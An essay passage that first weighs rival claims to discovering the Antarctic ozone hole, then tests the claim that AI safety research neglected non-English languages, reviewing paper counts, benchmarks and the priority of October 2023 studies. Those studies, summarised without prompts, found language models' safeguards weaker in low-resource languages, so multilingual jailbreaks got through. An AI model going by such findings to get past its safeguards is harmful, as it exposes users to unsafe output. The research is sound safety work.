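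The British researchers Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) described a decline in ozone over many years in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They argued that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had not changed, so the cause was probably chemical. They suggested that extreme cold made the air over Antarctica unusually sensitive to the growing amount of chlorine. An American airborne expedition confirmed the role of chlorine in 1987, although the decisive reactions turned out to take place on the surfaces of polar clouds.

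Chubachi was therefore the first to report abnormally low ozone in one spring, and the British were the first to report a long decline and link it to chlorine. This probably explains why specialists still credited different people in 1988. *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter in an international assessment, credits the British with first reporting "a significant change" in springtime ozone. At a symposium in Göttingen that August, a speaker reviewing the subject presented Chubachi's poster as the first report of the decrease. Chubachi told Nemoto that naming one discoverer was meaningless because each study had built on earlier ones, although the British had not built on his.

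### How other scientists received the Japanese report

In Greece, Chubachi found that his was the only presentation on Antarctic ozone. As he remembers it, most of the discussion was about the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. His poster got no particular response, and he went home wondering why he had spent so much money to get there. Sasaki (2007), in *オゾン層* ("The ozone layer"), likewise writes that few researchers saw the poster's significance, and that the field was in uproar only after the British linked the loss to CFCs.

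A more dramatic version comes from Martin Heimann, who writes in a comment under Schmidt's post that people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his instrument's calibration. Heimann gives no source, and the claim remains uncorroborated. Chubachi's own account mentions no such advice, and he made the checks he describes on his own initiative in Antarctica.

A Japanese magazine had published a similar story in January 1988, in which people around Chubachi blamed bad data or a faulty instrument while he struggled on alone. Chubachi objected to that story in his reply to Nemoto, saying that Japan's meteorological agency had checked the data and sent them to the world ozone data centre in Canada, and that people had encouraged him to take part in the symposium. His reply doesn't rule out a sceptical remark in Greece, but the case for neglect doesn't depend on one.

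The audience may have understood the poster and still seen nothing remarkable in it. Iwasaka (2014), in *オゾンホール* ("The ozone hole"), explains that scientists then measured Antarctic ozone mainly to study sudden warmings of the stratosphere, and used ozone to track the movement of air. A drop at one station normally meant that different air had moved overhead. Chubachi's abstract emphasized a warming, which would have encouraged that interpretation.

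The British paper in *Nature* did not cite Chubachi. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Jon Shanklin* (1999), Shanklin explains that he didn't learn of Chubachi's paper until long afterwards. But he had seen Syowa's readings in the data centre's published tables and noticed that they were low, though he considered them inconclusive because the record was shorter and patchier than Halley's. The missing citation therefore shows that he didn't know the paper, but nobody could have learned from the reference list that he knew the data.

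The British also had little time to find the paper, which came out in December 1984. Shanklin had already written up his own case for a decline in early November. Specialists soon used the Japanese work after the *Nature* paper appeared. Susan Solomon and colleagues used Chubachi's measurements in their 1986 paper on the polar clouds. Chubachi's team had sent up about 50 balloons over the year, which showed how ozone varied with height. He told Hayashida that nobody else had a full year of such measurements from the period when the loss began.

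### What NASA knew before May 1985

Two members of NASA's team, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, say that the team found the loss in its own data before the British published. Processing was running about nine months late, so the readings for October 1983 did not go through the computers until June 1984. To calculate the total ozone, the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. (Schmidt gives the cut-off as 180 units.)

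The software flagged so much of the Antarctic data that the NASA team investigated. The team ruled out a fault in the satellite, then looked for measurements from the ground. The South Pole station, whose readings had reassured Chubachi about 1982, had reported about 300 units for 1983, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The team trusted the station, but its 1983 readings were wrong. According to Schmidt, the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the group responsible withdrew the figures in 1986.

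Halley's measurements could have settled the matter, but the British had not sent them to the Canadian data centre. Syowa's low readings would also have helped, though Bhartia and McPeters don't say whether anyone looked for them. In October 1984 NASA received new readings from the South Pole station, which agreed with the satellite. That December, the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August.

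The abstract is good evidence of what NASA knew, because the team submitted it five months before the British paper appeared and it describes the anomaly. The talk's title refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" over the south polar region in October 1983 and 1984. Schmidt later added a copy of the abstract to his post.

The evidence for events before December 1984 is mostly people's later accounts, which disagree on dates. Bhartia and McPeters say processing took place in June 1984, while Schmidt says it started in August. The interviewer for the American Institute of Physics, who had looked into NASA's side of the story, says the team identified the loss in July.

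The exact month matters little for priority, but the dates help test a rumour, repeated by Lu, that NASA staff looked at the readings their software had ignored only after they heard in Greece about the Japanese finding. All three dates fall before the Greek symposium in September, so the rumour is probably false. The December abstract can't disprove it, because the team submitted that abstract after the symposium.

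Farman remembered NASA's part less favourably. In an oral history quoted by a reader under Schmidt's post, he says that NASA was flagging about 70% of its October data but that "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Farman was in Cambridge and couldn't see the team's work directly, and Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own reputations. The abstract supports Bhartia and McPeters on the main point, and even Farman says that NASA knew before May, perhaps by January. But we have only their word that the team worked as quickly as they say.

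Neither side explains why nobody at NASA noticed sooner. In an interview with NASA, Bhartia says there were hints in 1981, although the hole was not clear until about 1983. The team may have been quick in 1984 but missed weaker signs in earlier years.

#### The letter of October 1983

The British had also asked NASA directly. On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island to report values of around 200 units at Halley. He asked whether satellites could confirm them, and whether El Chichón might be the cause. Wallops replied on 29 November that it had passed his letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. But Wallops handled measurements from balloons, rockets and the ground, while another centre, Goddard, managed the satellite instruments. Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that the letter reached Goddard.

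This letter does not prove that NASA ignored a warning. Bhartia and McPeters reply that nobody could have confirmed the values in 1983, because the satellite data were still unprocessed, and that a value of about 200 units was not surprising in itself, because satellites had occasionally recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970. Both points are fair. But if the letter had been in Goddard's files in June 1984, the team would have known that a second instrument had found low ozone, and might not have had to wait until October for confirmation.

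In a comment under Schmidt's post, Shanklin says he also wrote to the centre that collected ground measurements for checking the satellites. He got no reply, which he calls fortunate, presumably because an answer might have ended the British lead.

Meanwhile, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, the British hesitated to publish partly because NASA's satellite should have detected such a large loss and nobody had announced one. This was a weak argument from silence, since NASA's data were months behind and the error at the South Pole was delaying its team.

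### How much difference the British paper made

Bhartia presented NASA's results in Prague in August 1985, about three months after the *Nature* paper. He showed a map of a hole covering the continent and a pair of maps for the same October day four years apart. The team had submitted its abstract the previous December, so it would very probably have given the talk even if the British had published nothing. The British therefore announced the loss about three months before NASA would have, and we can estimate that lead without a lead-time model.

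The news could also spread through a meeting of leading ozone scientists, which Donald Heath, who led NASA's satellite ozone science team, had begun organising in 1984. It took place in Salzburg later in August 1985, and the maps attracted a lot of attention. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who had given the 1974 warning, borrowed an image and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. The *Nature* paper surely increased interest in the maps, but the meeting would have happened without it.

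The British lead was longer by other measures. NASA's team never published its Prague paper, and NASA's first journal article on the decline came out in August 1986, 15 months after the British one. The team might have taken even longer without competition.

The British also had better evidence about the cause. Some scientists attributed the ozone loss to the 11-year solar cycle, and the satellite record was too short to rule that out. Halley's record went back to 1957, so it covered more than one cycle. Older measurements from Syowa and the South Pole were also available, but the decline was harder to see in them.

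Schmidt thinks others would have found the hole soon enough to have a similar effect on negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out CFCs. That seems likely, since even NASA's journal article appeared about a year before countries signed the treaty. Bhartia and McPeters point out that plans for a phase-out had begun before anyone discovered the hole.

Which group published first depended partly on luck. The new South Pole readings convinced NASA's team in October 1984, only weeks before Shanklin convinced Farman and Gardiner with his November write-up. If the South Pole operators had read the right channels in 1983, NASA could have announced the ozone loss in the summer of 1984, and textbooks would probably credit NASA with the discovery.

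The Japanese report alone would probably have changed little. There is no sign that it led anyone to investigate in the eight months between the Greek symposium and the *Nature* paper. Ozone at Syowa had varied too much before 1980 for a steady decline to be visible, and Chubachi hadn't proposed a cause that might have alarmed people.

If someone from NASA had stopped at the poster in September 1984, the team would have saved only about a month, because confirmation came from the South Pole in October. News of Chubachi's first talk in Japan could have saved about four months if it had reached the team by June. Chubachi argues that the point of publishing strange data is to draw out similar data from others. Two other groups had such data in 1984, but his report seems to have reached neither.

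### What survives of the usual story

British scientists were the first to publish evidence of a long-term decline in ozone and to link it to chlorine. NASA's software did set aside the low readings, but it did not delete them. The rest of the usual story is wrong or doubtful.

| Claim in the usual story | What happened | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The British were the first to report unusually low ozone | Chubachi reported it in Japan in 1983 and in Greece in 1984 | Dated talks and papers, and his own account in Japanese |
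| The software hid the loss from NASA | The large number of flagged readings alerted the team | The NASA team's later account, with no document from mid-1984 to confirm it |
| NASA noticed only after the *Nature* paper | The team had described the anomaly by December 1984 | A conference abstract submitted before the *Nature* paper appeared |
| The loss would have gone unnoticed without the British | NASA presented it three months later | The same abstract, and a meeting that NASA's Heath had begun organising in 1984 |

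## Did AI safety research overlook languages other than English?

Critics say that AI safety research neglected how safely language models behave in languages other than English, and that people outside the field's hubs raised the issue first. No AI risk is as well documented in letters and dated papers as the ozone hole, but there are enough public documents to apply most of the same tests to this claim.

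Researchers often say that AI safety research has neglected languages other than English. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, write that safety work and its benchmarks "still largely target English and a handful of high-resource languages". High-resource languages are those with plenty of digital text for training. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe a large gap in safety between a few dominant languages and many others.

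A testable version of the whole claim is that between 2020 and 2024, research on the safety of large language models dealt with other languages far less than with English, and that the first people to point out that safeguards might be weaker in those languages worked outside the United States and Britain. Treating those two countries as the field's hub is debatable, and the choice affects the answer.

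### How much the field published

The main count comes from *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), by Yong, Ermis and colleagues at Brown University and Cohere Labs. They reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language and computing. English-only papers outnumbered papers on other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Even Chinese appeared in only about a tenth as many papers as English. About half of the English papers (50.6%) don't name the language studied.

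The review gives no overall share for English-only work, but its figures imply a share of at least 64% in 2024. That minimum assumes all 300 papers dated from 2024, in which case a lead of 83 would mean about 191 English-only papers against 109 others. If only half of them dated from 2024, the share that year would be 78%.

The trend is less clear. Yong and colleagues call the gap "growing", and the difference in the number of papers did grow, but the English-only share need not have grown with it. If a field published 10 English-only papers and 5 others in one year, and 166 and 83 a few years later, the difference would rise from 5 to 83 while English-only papers stayed at two-thirds of the total.

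The search terms are a bigger worry. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* that the review selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. Yong and colleagues found that 28% of the hits were false positives. The search would also have missed papers on toxicity, hate speech or bias whose abstracts use neither word. Much of the early work in other languages was on those subjects, so the count probably makes the field look somewhat more English than it was. The count also leaves out machine learning conferences, company reports and anything published in Chinese or Portuguese. Two of the five reviewers had written one of the first studies of the problem, so they had some stake in finding it neglected.

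In a newer count, Krasnodębska and colleagues, most of them at NASK, a research institute in Warsaw, found 43 papers on safety in several languages from June 2021 to June 2025, with noticeable growth from late 2023. This is a minimum, because they read only the first ten pages of about 2,500 Google Scholar results. That search produced 43 candidates, and two other sources raised the pool to 68, so the search had found at most 63% of the papers they considered. Reading the 68 in full brought the number back down to 43, by coincidence. They also set out to omit papers on a single language, which would exclude a safety test written only for Korean. They didn't count English papers, so their figure can't show what share of safety research covered several languages.

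*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) covers only languages with little digital text. The team, which includes researchers at institutions in Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa, narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, using a language model for part of the screening. They complain that earlier reviews, including the one by Yong and colleagues, group African languages under a general "low-resource" category. If so, those reviews provide little information about Africa in particular.

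Counting datasets by language is a check that doesn't depend on the word "safety" appearing in an abstract. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. The rest may cover other languages less well than they seem to. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of some 20 multilingual resources and found that claims of broad coverage "routinely dissolve on inspection" of a single language. A count of languages, such as the 111 that Krasnodębska and colleagues found across their datasets, is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone tested each one.

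All of this supports the claim that the field published much less on other languages than on English. Whether it published too little depends on the standard used. It plainly did relative to the number of speakers, since most people don't speak English. The industry agrees, at least about testing. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in other languages. But research on language and computing leans towards English in general, and nobody seems to have run the same count on ACL papers about other topics, such as summarisation. If 75% of those were also English-only, safety researchers would have focused on English no more than the rest of their discipline did.

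The size of the danger also matters, and it may be shrinking for widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared models' safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, on English prompts and on the same number of prompts in each of four languages, including English. Two models scored 1.00 on both. The other 12 scored 0.03 lower on average across the four languages, and one of them dropped from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English is one of the four, the average gap between English and the other three is about 0.04, which is still small. These results also don't show how safe models are in the thousands of languages that no benchmark includes.

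### Who raised it, and when

The documents that bear on priority run from 2019 to the present:

- In 2019 researchers in Italy published a multilingual dataset of replies to online hate speech. In 2020 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran a public contest to detect toxic comments in several languages. Both dealt with what people write online, not with what a chatbot says.
- In 2021 Nozza and colleagues, at Bocconi University in Milan, measured how often language models completed sentences in a hurtful way in six languages. The collection that Krasnodębska and colleagues assembled begins that June.
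- In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledged that the company had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English.
- In April 2023 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a safety benchmark in Chinese.
- On 2 October 2023 Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, released what they call the first multilingual safety benchmark for large language models. They worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its Shenzhen campus and the Chinese company Tencent.
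- Within days, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, reported that the model's safeguards were much weaker in some languages with little training data. All three worked at Brown University.
- In the same month came *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), from the Chinese company Alibaba's research academy in Singapore, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, a laboratory in Hangzhou and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.
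- In January 2024 *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training in a high-resource language made a model less harmful, while the same training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement.
- Between March and June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers with 45 languages among them looked for flaws in the company's next major model.
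- By 2025 governments had joined in. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with eight partners, from Kenya to the European Union, that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against deliberate misuse proved the weakest, especially outside English.

Wang and colleagues had professional translators check 2,800 test items in each of ten widely used languages, then ran the items on four models. According to the automated grading, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English items and an average of 15.9% of the items in the other languages. ChatGPT was also the grader, and it was wrong about one time in nine. When two people judged a sample of the answers covering five kinds of risk, they found 2.3% unsafe in English and an average of 8.5% unsafe in seven other languages. This gap was smaller, but the unsafe rate was still higher in each of the seven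 languages than in English.

#### What OpenAI admitted in March 2023

The *GPT-4 System Card* matters most for the claim that nobody in the field had noticed. In a footnote, OpenAI writes that its safeguards "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance", and that most of its training data, including the data for safety training, is in English. Elsewhere it says that the outside experts who probed the model typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI was one of the field's central institutions, so at least some members knew of the gap almost seven months before the October papers. (The same document warns that relying on the model too much could lead to the loss of important skills, which is the deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard call overlooked.)

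Two things weaken the footnote as evidence. First, it states a lack of testing, and its only example of an error is a system that mistakes harmless text for hate speech in another culture. The October papers documented the opposite error, in which the model helps when it should refuse. A reader could easily infer the second error from the first, but OpenAI didn't state it. Second, the footnote may have been added after March 2023. The copy now on OpenAI's website mentions an image generator that the company released only in the autumn of 2023, so somebody edited the file after March. There is no particular reason to think that they added the footnote, and Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 when they say that most safety research has focused on English. A copy archived in March 2023 would show whether the footnote was there then.

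#### Which papers count as coming from outside

The three studies from October 2023 look like outside work or hub work depending on how one assigns a paper to a place.

| Rule for calling a paper outside work | *All Languages Matter* | *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author works in the San Francisco area, Oxford or London | Outside | Outside | Outside |
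| No author works in the United States or Britain | Outside | Hub | Outside |
| At least one institution is in a middle-income country | Outside (Shenzhen) | Hub | Outside (Hangzhou) |
| Every institution is in a middle-income country | Hub | Hub | Hub |

Under the strictest rule, none of the three papers is outside work. Classifying them by funding gives yet another result. A Hong Kong government fund supported the first paper, and the American company Cisco supported the second. Alibaba's academy provided most of the support for the third, but one author also had a grant from Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.

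None of these rules fits the usual picture of an outsider well. Tencent and Alibaba are among the largest technology companies, and critics who say that outsiders saw the problem first usually mean communities with far less money. None of the three papers lists an institution in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Researchers there may well have noticed the problem earlier, since their users would have run into it daily, but evidence of that would have to come from other sources. A rule based on where the authors grew up might give a different result, but the papers don't provide that information.

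Who raised the topic first depends as much on what counts as raising it as on place. If measuring harmful output in other languages is enough, the Milan group was two years ahead of everyone who raised it in October 2023. The earliest known public warning about a chatbot's safeguards is OpenAI's own. The earliest known safety test of a chatbot in a language other than English came from Beijing, and the earliest known broad comparison across languages came from Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

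### What the timeline leaves open

#### Private knowledge

OpenAI knew about the weakness before the public did, because Yong, Menghini and Bach told the company before they released their paper. It may have known much earlier. The March footnote mentions "some evidence" that safeguards carry over to other languages, so someone had presumably looked at a few results. If those results included the failures that Wang and colleagues later measured, the company knew of the risk and published only a milder version of it, but it may have seen only a few reassuring spot checks. The pre-launch test results, broken down by language, would show whether it had seen those failures.

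There is even less evidence about other companies. Their silence is only weak evidence that they overlooked other languages, since a company that found its safeguards failing in a particular language would have been unlikely to announce it.

#### Whether later authors cite the early work

Later papers cite the early studies but don't always get their order right. Lemofouet and colleagues present the Brown paper as early evidence and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges* as building on it, though both appeared in the same month. They mention the benchmark by Wang and colleagues separately, under 2024, the year of its formal publication. A reader would conclude that the American group came first, but the Hong Kong group preceded it by days. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), on models that agree with users too readily, credits the Brown and Singapore papers and *The Language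 Barrier* with showing the weakness, but does not cite Wang and colleagues in that sentence. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) cites both the Brown paper and the later review.

Three papers are far too few to tell whether this is the same pattern as American papers' tendency to under-cite Chinese chemists. The Brown paper also had a more striking title and targeted a single famous model, either of which could have brought it more citations. Still, three studies of nearly the same question, from different places in the same month, are about as good a comparison as a critic could hope for. A critic could count how often every later paper on the subject cites each of the three.

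The early authors also overlooked some related work. Even a June 2024 version of *All Languages Matter* cites neither of the other October papers and none of the older multilingual work on toxicity. The Brown group did cite the datasets from 2019 and 2020.

#### Whether someone else would have found it

The October papers look like a case of multiple discovery. The Brown group's references list web pages visited between 11 and 14 September, more than two weeks before Wang and colleagues posted their preprint, so the group can't have got the idea from it. They could have heard about the idea in conversation, though nothing suggests that they did.

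If nobody outside the United States and Britain had worked on the problem, the field would therefore still have learned of it that October. By that measure, the outsiders' lead was a few days. The dates make the lead look a little shorter than it was, because a large machine learning conference had its deadline at the end of September and many groups post their papers just afterwards. One of the three might have been ready months earlier, but even a lead of half a year would be short.

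It is harder to say what would have happened without any of the three. OpenAI had already acknowledged the gap in a footnote, and by the following spring it was recruiting testers in dozens of languages. It may have been responding to the October papers or to complaints from users, or following a plan it had made when it wrote the footnote. The growth in papers from late 2023 doesn't settle the question, since research on language models was growing quickly in English too. Any plans OpenAI made before October 2023 for testing its next model would show whether it was going to act anyway.

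### Verdict on each part

There is good evidence that AI safety research neglected languages other than English, but it didn't overlook them in the strict sense of failing to notice them. One of the field's leading companies noticed that it had hardly tested its model in other languages, said so in a footnote, and released the model.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Document that would decide or overturn it |
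|---|---|---|
| From 2020 to 2024 the field published much less on other languages than on English | Supported | A recount that adds machine learning conferences, preprints and abstracts about toxicity or bias |
| It published less than the topic deserved | Supported if research should follow the number of speakers; undecided if the standard is the rest of language research | The same count for ACL papers on another subject |
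| Nobody in the field knew | Refuted | A copy of the *GPT-4 System Card* archived in March 2023 |
| People outside the United States and Britain were the first to warn that a chatbot's safeguards might not work in other languages | Undecided, with OpenAI ahead on present evidence | A dated warning from elsewhere before March 2023 |
| They were the first to publish a broad test across languages | Supported, by days | A company's test report from before October 2023 |
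| Later authors gave them less credit than they deserved | Undecided | The reference lists of papers on the subject since October 2023 |
| Without them, the field would have missed the problem | Refuted | The Brown group's drafts from September 2023, which would confirm that it worked independently |
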